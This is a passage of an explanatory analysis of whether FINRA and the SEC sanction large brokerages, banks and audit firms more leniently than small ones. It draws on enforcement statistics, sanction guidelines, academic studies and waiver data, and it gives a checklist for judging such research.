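Regulators often assign cases by skill. Feinstein warns that if some groups of taxpayers systematically get better auditors, comparisons between the groups will be biased. FINRA sends complex matters to specialised teams. According to ThinkAdvisor, a FINRA official said in 2021 that it could now pick the best people for any investigation in the country. This may well improve enforcement, but it makes FINRA's cases harder to study.

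Changes in rules or staff can also help show whether treatment is unequal, if they happen for reasons unrelated to how firms are behaving. Suppose the invented self-regulator moves charging decisions from a committee of large members to its own staff. The share of detected violations that lead to a charge then rises from 17 to 35 per cent at large firms, and from 50 to 55 per cent at small ones. The 5-point rise at small firms is an estimate of how much the large firms' rate would have risen without the reform, so the estimated effect of the reform is the other 13 points of the large firms' 18-point rise. This assumes that the two rates would otherwise have risen by the same amount, and that large firms did not change their conduct in response.

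A sudden change can also expose misconduct that had gone unnoticed. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its clients had to find new auditors, who went over the books again. The economist Alexander Dyck and his co-authors used this episode to estimate that about 5 to 15 per cent of companies engage in misconduct, according to Hahn and colleagues.

The SEC could directly estimate how much FINRA misses at large and small firms, without waiting for a collapse, by re-examining a sample of the firms FINRA has examined in each group. The US tax authority did something similar in a 1976 study that Feinstein describes. Its examiners audited a set of returns in the usual way, then re-examined some of them with extra information and found considerable evasion that the first round had missed.

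### A checklist for judging a study

- What does it divide by? Counts per firm or per representative say little without some measure of violations, harm or gains.
- How does it define a large firm? Headcount, revenue and fees paid can each put the same firm in a different group.
- Does it begin with examinations or referrals, or only with published cases?
- Does it compare similar conduct, harm and disciplinary history, and does it know what staff originally wanted to charge?
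- If it estimates undetected violations, which variables affect only violation or only detection, and does the result survive a different assumption about detection?
- Did chance or an outside event determine who decided the cases or which rules applied?
- Are there enough large-firm cases? A self-regulator that brings 30 in one year could bring 20 or 40 in the next through luck alone.

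## Do FINRA's sanctions fall harder on small firms?

The law firm CSG Law counted 103 formal actions against small firms in 2025 and found that actions against large firms fell by more than 30 per cent that year. Its figures show that since 2020, actions against small firms have risen by more than 90 per cent, while those against large firms have fallen by about 32 per cent. Lisa Colone, who leads the firm's securities enforcement practice and was once chief counsel of FINRA's enforcement department, told InvestmentNews that there could be legitimate reasons for the increase, but she thought the numbers strengthened small firms' belief that FINRA treats them more harshly.

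FINRA disputes the 90 per cent figure but agrees that actions against small firms went up. Its spokesperson said its own analysis showed "a far more modest increase" since 2020, without saying how large. FINRA's *Key Statistics* page doesn't break down disciplinary actions by firm size, so outsiders can't use it to settle the disagreement.

Published counts of FINRA's disciplinary actions may differ because they include different cases. FINRA reported 730 new disciplinary actions in 2024, while the law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 552 and the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, counted 544. FINRA's total includes minor rule violations and cases it handles on behalf of exchanges. Anyone counting by firm size also has to decide how to count a case that names both a firm and its owner, and whether to use the firm's size when it broke the rule or when FINRA charged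 it.

Chance could explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it. A 27 per cent rise to 103 actions implies about 81 in 2024. If cases arise independently, a change of that size would happen by chance about one year in ten. A 90 per cent rise since 2020 implies about 54 actions that year, and a change that large would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. Even a 40 per cent rise since 2020 would be hard to attribute to chance.

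### Actions per firm and per representative

FINRA's annual *Industry Snapshot* (2026) gives the number of firms and representatives in each size class. InvestmentNews reported how fast the number of actions against large firms fell but not the number itself, so the rates for large firms below are limits, not estimates.

| | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, end of 2025 | 2,832 | 155 |
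| Registered representatives | 60,329 | 540,984 |
| Representatives per firm | 21 | 3,490 |
| Formal actions in 2025 | 103 | At most about 320 |
| Actions per 100 firms | 3.6 | Above 3.6 if there were six or more actions |
| Actions per 10,000 representatives | 17 | At most 6 |

CSG Law found that FINRA brought 127 fewer actions in 2025 than in 2024, a drop of about 23 per cent, which implies a total of about 425 in 2025. Subtracting the 103 against small firms leaves about 320 against mid-size firms, large firms and individuals, which is the upper limit for large firms. Even if all of those had been against large firms, large firms would have faced only a third as many actions per representative as small ones.

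FINRA almost certainly sanctions large firms more often per firm than small ones. Six actions against large firms would be enough to make their rate higher, and FINRA imposed ten fines of $1 million or more in 2025, which few small firms could pay. Neither rate measures strictness, because nobody knows how many violations each group committed.

The change over time is more informative, and it doesn't depend on the missing count. During 2025 the number of small firms fell from 2,891 to 2,832, while the number of large firms rose from 149 to 155. Allowing for these changes, actions per small firm rose by about 30 per cent and actions per large firm fell by about a third. A large firm's chance of facing an action, relative to a small firm's, therefore roughly halved. It has fallen to a little over a third of its 2020 level, on CSG Law's figures. If FINRA is right and actions against small firms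 rose by only, say, 30 per cent over that period, the relative chance has still fallen by about half.

Either large firms committed fewer violations relative to small ones, or FINRA found fewer of theirs, or it charged fewer of those it found. In InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026), Brian Rubin, a partner at Eversheds Sutherland, gives three reasons for the overall decline in cases. One is that the stock market has done well, which should have reduced cases against small firms too. Another is that there are fewer firms and representatives. The number of firms did fall, from 3,394 in 2021 to 3,184 in 2025, but the number of representatives rose from about 612,000 to 640,000.

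Rubin's remaining reason is that FINRA has been "working with firms to resolve issues rather than go to enforcement". This could explain why the two groups diverged, if private resolutions go mainly to firms with big compliance departments. FINRA doesn't publish private resolutions by firm size, so outsiders can't check whether they do.

FINRA's priorities may also have affected the mix of small and large firms it charged. It prioritises cases that involve repeat offenders or harm to customers, especially older people. If such cases are more common at small brokerages, a smaller programme that concentrates on them would bring a larger share of its cases against small firms. To test this, a researcher would need to know which violations the 103 cases involved and whether large firms that did the same things avoided formal charges.

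Meanwhile, enforcement as a whole has shrunk. FINRA brought more than 1,300 cases in 2015, three times as many as in 2025, although the number of firms fell by only about a fifth. The decline may be continuing. O'Donnell (2026), in *FINRA settled actions for MSRB rule violations in 2026 so far down*, reported fewer settlements over municipal bond rules than a year earlier. Benjamin Edwards, an associate dean at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas law school, told her it was hard to know whether this was a blip or an early sign of a "meeker, milder FINRA".

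### How one fine moves the total

Case counts don't reflect the size of fines. Eversheds Sutherland also totals the fines, using FINRA's monthly disciplinary reports, news releases and online databases. By its tally, total fines rose by 27 per cent in 2025 while cases fell by 22 per cent. But that year's total included a single $26 million fine against two companies in the Robinhood group, an online brokerage, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*.

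| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 without Robinhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 552 | 431 | 430 |
| Total fines | $59 million | $75 million | About $50 million |
| Average per case | $107,000 | $174,000 | About $116,000 |
| Fines of $1 million or more | 15 | 10 | 9 |

The average fine per case rose by 63 per cent, but if Robinhood is excluded, it rose by about 9 per cent and total fines fell by 15 per cent.

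The ten fines of $1 million or more came to at least $42 million, more than half of the year's total. Two were at least $5 million, two were between $2.5 million and $3.2 million, and six were between $1 million and $1.6 million. The other 421 cases averaged less than $80,000 each.

Total fines are a poor measure of how strictly FINRA treats large firms, because its staff might be lenient in a hundred ordinary cases and still have a record year from one exceptional case. The median fine in each size class would be a better guide, since it would be the same whether Robinhood paid $26 million or $260 million. However, InvestmentNews's account of the tally does not divide the fines by firm size. Even Robinhood's size class isn't obvious, because an online broker can serve millions of customers with relatively few representatives.

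Restitution to customers fell by 35 per cent in 2025, to about $15 million, but ThinkAdvisor reported that total sanctions rose by 77 per cent to $154 million. Subtracting fines and restitution from that total leaves about $64 million of disgorgement, the surrender of illicit profits, compared with about $5 million in 2024. 2025 therefore looks like a much harsher year or a somewhat milder one, depending on which total is used.

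The largest fines also seem largely unrelated to customers' losses. Only $6 million of the restitution came from cases with fines of $1 million or more. Failures to guard against money laundering accounted for the most money in fines, followed by misleading communications and failures in trade reporting and record-keeping. The largest fines may therefore involve quite different misconduct from the typical small-firm case, which makes the amounts harder to compare.

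### Different fines for different sizes

Since September 2022, FINRA's *Sanction Guidelines* have contained one set of fine ranges for small firms and another for mid-size and large ones. The stated aim is to make fines a meaningful deterrent and "more than the cost of doing business".

For small firms, the revision raised the minimum fine in every range to at least $5,000, because FINRA does not routinely settle formal cases for less. It otherwise changed their ranges for only four serious offences: fraud, excessive trading in a customer's account, private deals outside the firm, and failure to answer FINRA's requests for information. FINRA also replaced a daily fine for late trading data with a range.

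For mid-size and large firms, the revision raised both ends of nearly every fine range. Nine guidelines, covering the most serious violations, now start at $50,000 and have no upper limit. The old ranges had upper limits, but FINRA had already exceeded them in some cases.

Relative to what the firms earn, a $50,000 minimum does not look much stricter than a $5,000 one. Suppose a small and a large brokerage both commit one of those nine violations, and each receives the lowest fine the guidelines could recommend for its class.

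| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $5 million | $5 billion |
| Representatives | 20 | 3,500 |
| Lowest recommended fine | $5,000 or more | $50,000 |
| Fine as a share of revenue | 0.1% or more | 0.001% |
| Fine per representative | $250 or more | $14 |

The large firm earns a thousand times as much as the small one but pays at most ten times as much. It would have to pay at least $5 million to lose the same share of its revenue. FINRA can impose such a fine because there is no upper limit, but it imposed only two of that size in 2025. Fines at the bottom of the range therefore do not rise in proportion to revenue. Whether higher fines do depends on the discretion of staff and hearing panels.

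Whether fines should keep pace with firm size depends on the violation. A missing report doesn't become more serious in proportion to the size of the firm that failed to file it, while a faulty pricing system that overcharges every customer does more harm at a bigger firm and makes the firm more money. Under the guidelines, adjudicators can account for this by weighing aggravating and mitigating facts. But a brokerage with 151 representatives and one with 20,000 start from the same range, so the adjustment for size is coarse.

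A hearing panel, made up of a hearing officer and two current or former industry members, starts with the sanction range for the firm's size but may decide that the other range fits better.

FINRA also says that it did not raise fines on larger firms in 2022. It studied sanctions from the previous several years and adjusted the ranges in its guidelines to match. This makes it harder to use the guidelines to judge whether sanctions are fair. If FINRA had been too lenient with large firms before 2022, the new ranges would have preserved that leniency, and a later settlement could fall well within them and still be too low.

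### Money from firms, careers from people

From 2020 to 2024 FINRA expelled 19 firms and suspended 16. In the same period it imposed 1,102 bars and 1,700 suspensions on individuals.

In June 2026 FINRA expelled Reid & Rudiger, a New York brokerage with nine brokers, for churning, or trading excessively in customers' accounts to earn commissions. *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning* (Kelly, 2026) describes the firm as already "dead in the water" by then. Expelling such a firm disrupts few customers, so the case is consistent with FINRA avoiding expulsions that could harm bystanders.

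But expulsions are too rare to show a size gap on their own. Only about one member in twenty is a large firm, so if FINRA had picked the 19 expelled firms at random, there would have been about a 40 per cent chance that none was large. Finding no large firms among them would therefore be weak evidence of special treatment.

Bars are more numerous. For *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars* (2024), the law professor James Fallows Tierney collected the BrokerCheck records of most brokers whom FINRA listed as barred between 1999 and 2023. He used software to classify the stated reasons for the bars, and he and research assistants coded the remaining records by hand. Almost four-fifths of the bars involved an alleged failure to comply with FINRA's requests for information. Many of these brokers may have refused to answer because they had stolen from or lied to customers, but the record of the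 bar won't necessarily show it.

FINRA imposes many of these bars in expedited proceedings, which have looser procedures than a disciplinary hearing. Tierney says in his introduction that expedited bars make up over a third of the total in an average year, but in his abstract he describes them as the majority. The SEC reviews these bars more deferentially. It can overturn an ordinary disciplinary bar as "excessive or oppressive", but it cannot overturn an expedited bar on that ground.

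Tierney's results are about individuals, and he does not present them as a comparison of large and small employers, but they suggest one way an employer's size could matter. A broker at a large firm can usually expect its legal department to notice a request from FINRA and help answer it. A broker at a tiny firm, or one who has just lost a job, may have to hire a lawyer or reply alone. If these brokers are less likely to reply, FINRA will bar a larger share of them even if it applies the same rule to everyone. Someone could test this by comparing the size of barred brokers' last employers with the size of the firms employing brokers who answered the same kind of request.

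In its 2022 guidelines, FINRA lowered the top of many fine ranges for individuals because they typically also receive a suspension or another non-monetary penalty. The kind of punishment therefore depends heavily on whether FINRA charges a firm or a person. At a ten-person brokerage, the owner may also be the supervisor and the compliance officer, so a charge of poor supervision can easily end the owner's career. At a firm with thousands of employees, many managers share the responsibility, and the firm may be the only party to settle, using its shareholders' money. Comparing fines on firms would not capture this difference.

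Bill Singer, a securities lawyer and longtime critic of FINRA, has pointed out that it fined 19 large firms for overstating their trading volumes but barred an individual broker for false figures. This isn't a fair test of whether firm size matters, because it compares companies with a person, and FINRA almost never excludes companies of any size. The offences may also differ in intent, since a firm can misreport its volumes because its reporting system is badly designed, whereas someone who invents a figure knows it's false.

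A fairer comparison would be between the 19 firms and small firms that also overstated their volumes. If FINRA only fined those small firms too, size doesn't explain the contrast. We would also need to know who was responsible for the numbers at the 19 firms, whether they knew the numbers were wrong, and whether FINRA charged any of them. Singer's complaint would be much stronger if FINRA took no action against employees of the 19 firms who knowingly inflated volumes, while it barred individuals at small firms for similar lies.

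### Investment bankers

Investment banking offers better evidence of leniency towards a powerful group. Investment bankers advise companies on mergers and raising money, and many work for the largest firms. Like retail brokers, they have to register with FINRA and follow its rules. In *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers*, Tuch (2014) collected every FINRA disciplinary matter from January 2008 to June 2013 and found that FINRA had sanctioned "remarkably few" investment bankers.

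Tuch offers some evidence that misconduct is more common than the few sanctions suggest. Judges in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, see bankers' conduct when shareholders sue over a merger. In 2011 a judge found that bankers had secretly manipulated the sale of the food company Del Monte to earn extra fees. The next year a judge criticised a prominent banker for hiding a serious conflict of interest from his client. Tuch looked up the bankers whom Delaware judges had criticised in their opinions and found no disciplinary actions on any of their records.

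This evidence is more useful than a count of sanctions because an outside body had already identified questionable conduct. It doesn't give a rate, since only certain deals end up in court. A judge's criticism is also not a finding that someone broke a FINRA rule. But the evidence makes it hard to argue that FINRA sanctioned so few bankers simply because they behaved well.

Tuch considers capture as an explanation, along with several that don't involve favouritism. FINRA may lack expertise in mergers, its rules may be too general to apply easily to bankers, and it puts protecting investors first. The last seems important, because a retail customer who loses her savings is likely to complain to FINRA, while a company that gets bad advice on a takeover has its own lawyers and can go to court.

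The study is therefore stronger evidence of a gap between lines of business than of a gap between large and small firms. Some investment banks are small firms that only give advice. If their bankers were as unlikely to face discipline as bankers at the largest firms, the type of work would explain the gap better than the size of the employer. Size would matter if FINRA disciplined bankers at the small firms much more often for similar conduct.

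Gadinis compared the SEC's penalties on large and small brokerages for similar violations. He left out FINRA's cases but noted that studying them would extend his inquiry. Tierney wrote a decade later that scholars still knew relatively little about what sanctions in this area looked like. FINRA publishes its settlements and decisions, so much of the material for such a study is available to anyone willing to code it.

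### The 2026 review of enforcement

FINRA had an opportunity to examine this question when it commissioned an outside review of its enforcement programme in July 2025. It asked the reviewers to consider the programme's governance, policies, processes and communications, and how the programme works with other departments and regulators. The review did not cover examinations and surveillance, where staff choose which firms to look at, or hearings, where panels decide contested cases.

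Eckert and Paredes (2026) did not test whether FINRA's outcomes were fair. They explain that their recommendations are the product of their personal judgement, "and not of data-driven analysis, empirical testing, or an audit". They took no position on whether FINRA should bring more or fewer cases. They did not set out to look for a gap between large and small firms, so the fact that they reported none is not evidence that none exists.

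None of their 24 recommendations is specifically about small firms. They do propose that FINRA consider faster resolution and "proportional relief" for technical violations that harmed no investors, where the firm has already fixed the problem or made an honest mistake. In context, "proportional" means in proportion to the seriousness of the violation, not to the firm's ability to pay.

Several other proposals could affect large and small firms differently. FINRA would avoid duplicating cases that the SEC or the Justice Department is already pursuing, which would probably help large firms most, since they are more likely to face several agencies at once. It would give credit for ordinary cooperation, not only "extraordinary" cooperation, which would reward firms that can afford thorough internal investigations. Firms could also challenge burdensome requests for information before a neutral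 official, perhaps for a fee that a small brokerage would find harder to justify.

Small firms might gain more from a broader plan for minor violations. FINRA can resolve some of these with a fine of up to $2,500. The reviewers want the plan to cover more rules and allow higher fines, so that fewer minor cases become full disciplinary actions. They also want FINRA to adopt time limits for bringing cases, with five years as one reasonable starting point for violations that have no specific tie to federal securities law. A firm with few staff may find it especially hard to reconstruct events older than that.

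A common complaint among small-firm executives is that FINRA has to keep up its number of "tickets". If staff believed that their superiors judged them by the number of cases, they would have a reason to pursue firms that settle quickly. Eckert and Paredes don't say that this happens, but they also recommend that FINRA recognise that case statistics are an imperfect measure of success and find ways to reward staff who resolve a matter well without a settlement or a disciplinary case. Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, responded that staff should focus on the right outcome in each matter, not on case numbers or fine amounts.

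The reviewers' recommendation on departures from the Sanction Guidelines is the most relevant to a gap between large and small firms. They want FINRA to record every departure centrally, explain it and review the record periodically, with senior approval for larger departures. They add that earlier settlements should not be the main justification for exceeding a recommended range. They don't restrict sanctions below the range in the same way, so FINRA could still use one lenient settlement with a large firm as its main justification for another.

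Such a record could still show whether large firms get below-range penalties more often than small ones, if FINRA sorted it by firm size. The reviewers also suggest that FINRA publish the number and types of matters it resolves through its Rapid Remediation programme, under which firms fix compliance problems without a formal case. If FINRA also broke those figures down by firm size, outsiders could check whether actions against large firms have fallen since 2020 because more matters are being resolved privately.

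## Are government regulators any stricter with large firms?

If FINRA does punish large firms less than small ones, this may be because large firms fund it, or because they are hard for any regulator to punish. Comparing FINRA with a regulator that large firms don't fund helps to separate these explanations. Suppose a self-regulator bars 20 per cent of defendants from small firms and 5 per cent of those from large firms, a gap of 15 percentage points. If a government agency with similar rules bars 20 and 8 per cent, only 3 of those 15 points could be due to fees, board seats or anything else peculiar to self-regulation.

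The SEC is a good comparison because it brings its own cases against the same brokerages, Congress sets its budget, and brokerages pay it no membership dues.

### The SEC's cases against brokerages

For his 2012 study, Gadinis collected all SEC actions against brokerages in 1998, 2005, 2006 and the first four months of 2007. He avoided the dot-com crash and the financial crisis in case they distorted the results, according to a law firm's summary, *Outcome of SEC Actions Appear to Favor Larger Broker-Dealers than Smaller Ones*. His first draft, *Is Investor Protection the Top Priority of SEC Enforcement?* (2009), defined big firms as those listed on a stock exchange, so a listed brokerage with 100 representatives would count as big and a private partnership with 10,000 as small. Such mismatches would tend to make any difference in how the SEC treated large and small firms look smaller.

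Big firms and their employees did better than small firms and theirs in three SEC decisions. In each case, the SEC decides whether to charge the firm, its employees or both; whether to sue in federal court or bring an administrative proceeding before one of its own judges; and which sanctions to choose. Court is riskier for defendants because a court injunction is more likely to lead to a ban from the industry.

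| | Big firms | Smaller firms |
|---|---|---|
| Cases against the firm alone | 40% | 10% |
| Employees who faced court | 44% | 73% |
| Defendants permanently barred in administrative proceedings | 5% | 25% |
| Fines | Similar | Similar |

The 40 and 10 per cent figures come from Gadinis's account of the published article, and the others come from the law firm's summary of the 2009 draft. Gadinis still found a difference in court proceedings and bans when he compared cases with the same violation and comparable harm. According to the summary, a big firm was 75 per cent less likely to go to court in such a comparison. The 75 per cent probably refers to odds, because a drop from 73 to 44 per cent lowers the probability by only about 40 per cent but the odds by about 70 per cent.

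These differences compound. Suppose the SEC brings 100 administrative cases against big firms and 100 against small ones, and charges at most one employee per case. If the table's percentages applied to those employees, the SEC would charge 60 at big firms and bar 3 of them, while at small firms it would charge 90 and bar about 22.

The January 2009 draft of the study covered only courts and sanctions, and tentatively suggested that officials favour firms that might later employ them. By August, Gadinis had retitled it *The SEC and the Financial Industry* and added the result on cases against the firm alone, along with another possible explanation, that limited resources weaken the SEC's position when it negotiates with big firms, as in the settlement example.

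The difference in bans is the hardest to defend. Barring one trader doesn't shut the bank down, so concern for bystanders can't explain the difference, and Gadinis sees no public policy reason to treat a trader at a bank better than one at a small brokerage.

### Were the small firms' violations worse?

The SEC might bar more people who work at small firms even if it ignored firm size, because the misconduct may differ. A case against a small brokerage may involve an owner who runs the whole firm as a fraud and should be barred from the industry, while a case against a large firm may involve a careless branch manager or a faulty reporting system.

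Gadinis tried to rule this out by controlling for the type of violation and the harm to investors. He measured harm by disgorgement, which misses losses that didn't enrich anyone. Velikonja's *Written Testimony* (2019) to a congressional subcommittee gives the example of accounting fraud, which can cost investors a lot while earning the culprits very little. Disgorgement is also often negotiated. If big firms bargained it down, their cases would look less harmful than they were, and the study would understate the SEC's leniency.

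Gadinis also read the cases in which the SEC charged someone with failing to supervise a subordinate, since better compliance systems should matter most there. He reports that the facts at big and small firms were so similar that the cases were "virtually indistinguishable from a law enforcement perspective". This is good evidence that how technical the cases were doesn't fully explain the gap. It is weaker evidence about firms that are fraudulent throughout, because an owner who runs the fraud will usually be charged with fraud rather than poor supervision.

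It isn't clear that large firms behave better. Velikonja, a law professor who maintains a database of SEC cases, describes the evidence as mixed. Large firms appear in more cases partly because of their size, since the median investment advisory firm has 10 advisers and the biggest has more than 30,000. But some large firms are also much more likely than others to hire advisers dismissed elsewhere for misconduct. Thomas Lee Hazen, a securities law scholar, told Roll Call that small firms had traditionally "done much worse things" than prestigious ones, and that this changed around 2000. If he is right, the objection applies better to Gadinis's cases from 1998 than to those from 2005 to 2007.

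Better lawyers could also explain the gap. Gadinis found that it persisted in cases where both big and small firms were likely to hire outside counsel, so it doesn't depend only on whether a firm has a lawyer. But a bank could still have far more to spend on a long case than a ten-person brokerage.

The result on cases against the firm alone is the easiest to explain without favouritism, because responsibility is usually more widely shared at a big firm than at one run by its owner. Paul Atkins, who became SEC chair in 2025, has argued that it is sometimes too hard or inappropriate to blame individuals who lacked full information or received bad advice.

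Atkins has also described a less innocent explanation. Managers may agree to a corporate penalty to "deflect personal responsibility", since the shareholders pay it. An owner-manager would bear the penalty himself, because the firm's money is his own.

### Does the pattern still hold?

The result on courts is the most dated. In *The SEC's Shift to Administrative Proceedings*, Choi and Pritchard studied cases against public companies outside finance after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let the SEC bring more cases before its own judges. The Supreme Court disrupted that system in *Lucia v. SEC* in 2018, and a year later Velikonja told Congress that the SEC had since filed only a few new contested cases before those judges. An administrative proceeding may therefore no longer be the advantage over court that it was in 2006.

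There is newer evidence on individuals, although it comes from an advocacy group. Schiffrin (2025), in *The SEC Must Hold Individuals Accountable for Corporate Misconduct*, lists settlements with some of the largest financial firms over about six months:

| Firm | Subject | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo and Merrill Lynch | Handling of customers' uninvested cash | $60 million in total |
| BMO Capital Markets | Supervision of bond traders | $40 million |
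| LPL Financial | Money-laundering controls | $18 million |
| Deutsche Bank | Late reports of suspicious activity | $4 million |
| Wells Fargo and LPL Financial | Deficient trading data | $0.9 million each |

The SEC charged no individuals in any of these cases, and every firm had settled with it before. Schiffrin's employer, Better Markets (2024), had earlier found that the SEC also charged no individuals in most of the cases highlighted in its 2023 enforcement report.

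These are selected cases, and neither report compares them with cases against small firms. Several also look technical, and a late report may have no single culprit, though somebody was presumably responsible for supervising BMO's traders. The list is consistent with Gadinis's result on cases against the firm alone, but it can't show whether the difference is still 40 per cent versus 10 per cent.

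That difference could soon change. Atkins has long argued that corporate penalties punish shareholders for what managers did, and he told Congress in 2025 that it was often more appropriate to pursue the individuals. Schiffrin worries that the SEC will drop the penalties without charging more people. This would help large firms most, since they are the ones that now settle by paying.

### The largest audit firms

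When the SEC charges a company with misreporting its accounts, it can also charge the auditor that was supposed to check them. *The SEC's Enforcement Record against Auditors* (Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal, 2018) examined 533 such cases from 1996 to 2009. The SEC charged the audit firm or one of its partners in 93 of them.

The design has an advantage over most studies of published penalties. It starts with companies that the SEC had already accused, so it can count the auditors the SEC took no action against.

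| | Largest audit firms | Other audit firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of listed companies' annual audits | 73% | 27% |
| SEC cases against their clients | 414 | 119 |
| Auditor charged | 43 (10%) | 50 (42%) |
| Auditor charged, before the 2002 reform | 22 of 143 (15%) | 35 of 67 (52%) |
| Auditor charged, after the 2002 reform | 21 of 271 (8%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |
| Investor lawsuits against clients that also named the auditor | 103 of 540 (19%) | 18 of 63 (29%) |

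The SEC was four times as likely to charge a smaller auditor as one of the largest. Kedia and colleagues found that the gap barely changed when they controlled for signs of how serious the misreporting was, such as how long it lasted and whether the company corrected its accounts. If the SEC had a 42 per cent chance of charging a smaller auditor, their estimate implies about a 10 per cent chance for one of the largest in a similar case. When they also controlled for the client's size and finances, which left 369 cases, the implied chance rose to about 13 per cent.

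Kedia and colleagues accept that the quality of the largest firms' audits, or their legal resources, might explain the result. If these firms did better audits, one might expect a smaller share of their clients to misreport, but they audited 73 per cent of companies and 78 per cent of those that the SEC accused of misreporting. That isn't conclusive, since their clients are bigger and the SEC may watch big companies more closely. A good auditor can also miss a well-hidden fraud and then prove that it did its job.

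The study uses investor lawsuits as a benchmark and finds no significant preference in them for or against the largest auditors. But private lawyers have an incentive to sue rich audit firms because those firms can pay, and this could cancel out a real difference in audit quality. The lawsuits therefore show that investors' lawyers and the SEC choose targets differently, but not which of them is closer to treating auditors equally.

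Once the SEC had charged an auditor, the size gap was much smaller. In similar cases, the largest firms and their partners scored 0.11 lower on a penalty index from 0 to 1, which gave the most weight to losing the right to practise before the SEC. Much of the difference was in the milder penalties. The SEC censured the auditor in 15 of 42 administrative cases involving the largest firms and 4 of 50 involving others. It permanently denied the right to practise in 8 of the 42 cases (19 per cent) and 12 of the 50 (24 per cent). The largest firms were no more likely than others to avoid court.

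The two studies also define leniency differently. Gadinis regards a case against the firm alone as lenient because the individuals escape. Kedia and colleagues found weak evidence that the SEC was less likely to charge the firm itself when it was one of the largest, and they describe this as lenient because the firm escapes. Either reading can be right, depending on who was to blame, but a researcher free to choose between them can find leniency in almost any pattern of charges. Bans are a more reliable measure because a ban is clearly a severe penalty.

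### Waivers for large banks

Some SEC settlements automatically limit how a company can raise money. A company that settles serious charges can lose the right to sell new securities to the public without first waiting for the SEC's approval, and "bad actor" rules can bar it from private fundraising. The SEC may waive either restriction for good cause.

Roll Call worked with Velikonja to look for these waivers in all 1,620 settlements from the 2008 to 2017 fiscal years. They judged that 762 would have triggered a disqualification. The SEC waived it in 197 of those cases, or 26 per cent, and most of the companies that benefited were large, including the four biggest US banks. Nearly all of the other 565 cases involved smaller firms or individuals. JPMorgan Chase settled seven cases that would have triggered a disqualification and received a waiver every time.

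In an earlier study covering 2003 to 2014, Velikonja found that large financial firms received almost 82 per cent of waivers but made up less than 4 per cent of SEC defendants. Per defendant, they received waivers about a hundred times as often as everyone else. But defendants are the wrong denominator, because many never faced disqualification, and a broker who has just lost his licence may have no securities to sell and no reason to ask for a waiver.

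A critique in American Banker similarly calls the large firms' share of waivers meaningless without the number of requests. It cites Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, as saying that the agency had recently approved only about half the requests for two types of waiver. The SEC doesn't publish refusals, so outsiders can't work out the approval rate for each size of firm. Velikonja partly fills this gap by reporting that financial firms owned by public companies almost always received a waiver when they were disqualified, but we still don't know how often small firms asked.

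Defenders of the waivers say that large firms have better compliance systems and that disqualification would punish a whole company for the acts of a few employees. The SEC's guidance counts the effect on third parties as a reason for a waiver. David Huntington, a former counsel to two SEC chairs, called waivers a "necessity". But he said that losing the faster route to public markets might cost a bank hundreds of thousands of dollars in paperwork and would not put it out of business.

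Bank of America's experience supports his estimate. In 2009 it said it could not operate without a waiver and refused to settle until it was sure of getting one, and the SEC gave in. In 2014 the bank lost the same privilege after two commissioners objected to another waiver. Velikonja reports that the loss did not harm the bank, and that Citigroup also did fine during the three years it was disqualified. She concludes that the SEC grants waivers to large firms because they would otherwise refuse to settle, not because they are unlikely to reoffend.

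The Bank of America case is better evidence for this than the totals. Although the bank paid no dues to the agency, it used its ability to refuse a settlement to get a concession it needed less than it claimed.

SEC Chair White said in 2015 that the agency would refuse a disqualification waiver where the misconduct warranted refusal, whatever the institution's size (LexBlog, *SEC Chair White Provides Views on Disqualifications and Waivers*, 2015). Two months later, five banks pleaded guilty to manipulating currency markets and kept their faster access to public markets. Winters writes that the SEC still tends to grant waivers to large repeat offenders on the day their settlements are announced (*Reframing the SEC’s Disqualification Waiver Decision-Making Process To Protect the Public Interest*, 2026).

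### Pressure to pursue large companies

Some critics think the SEC has the opposite bias. Bondi (2018), a lawyer who once worked for Atkins at the SEC, told Congress that the agency's emphasis on enforcement statistics encourages it to pursue minor or unintentional violations at large companies, because those cases produce large penalties. He would prefer that it bring fewer, more difficult cases against Ponzi schemes and fraudulent sales operations, which do more damage to ordinary investors. His complaint is compatible with Gadinis's findings, since an agency that wants big penalties could bring too many cases against large firms and still penalize their employees lightly.

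*Assessing the SEC’s Role As Enforcer Against Financial Misconduct* relies on a change in SEC enforcement, which became stricter with large firms after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 reform that followed the Enron scandal. The audit data partly fit this. Clients of the largest auditors made up 68 per cent of the SEC's misreporting cases before the reform and 84 per cent afterwards, but the number of cases in which the SEC charged one of those auditors barely changed, from 22 to 21. Congress and public anger can apparently make a government regulator tougher on large companies without making it tougher on their auditors.

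A time limit that applies equally to everyone can still favour firms that hide misconduct well. The SEC generally had five years from a violation to seek a fine. Velikonja found that about half its cases against brokerages from 2010 to 2018 included older violations, compared with 12 per cent of insider trading cases. She expects time limits to help the most sophisticated Wall Street firms, although they also help small-time fraudsters whose victims are slow to notice. FINRA would have the same problem if it adopted the five-year limit that Eckert and Paredes suggested as a starting point.

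### What could be specific to self-regulators

Much of this could happen at any regulator. A bank can refuse to settle with FINRA as easily as with the SEC, and its managers can protect themselves by offering either regulator the shareholders' money. If FINRA had a size gap like the one Gadinis found at the SEC, these pressures might explain the whole gap.

However, only a self-regulator depends on its members' fees and gives them seats on its board. Because the same brokerages answer to both FINRA and the SEC, a researcher could test whether this matters by coding FINRA's cases as Gadinis coded the SEC's and comparing the gap between large and small firms at each regulator. Comparing large firms with one another would be even more useful. If those that pay the highest fees or have an executive on FINRA's board did better than other large firms at FINRA, but not at the SEC, their fees or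 board seats would be a plausible reason.

A researcher comparing FINRA with the SEC would have to allow for differences in their work. Most of FINRA's bars involve unanswered requests for information, so comparing them with the SEC's bans for fraud or poor supervision would be misleading. The SEC may also take over the worst cases at large firms, which would leave FINRA with milder cases against those firms and make its penalties look lenient even if they were fair.

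Fees could still influence FINRA even if the gap between its treatment of large and small firms were the same as the SEC's. The SEC may be lenient with large firms for reasons that matter less at FINRA. For example, it might worry about destabilising a whole banking group, while FINRA oversees only the group's brokerage arm. If FINRA were just as lenient without that worry, its dependence on fees would be an obvious possible explanation.

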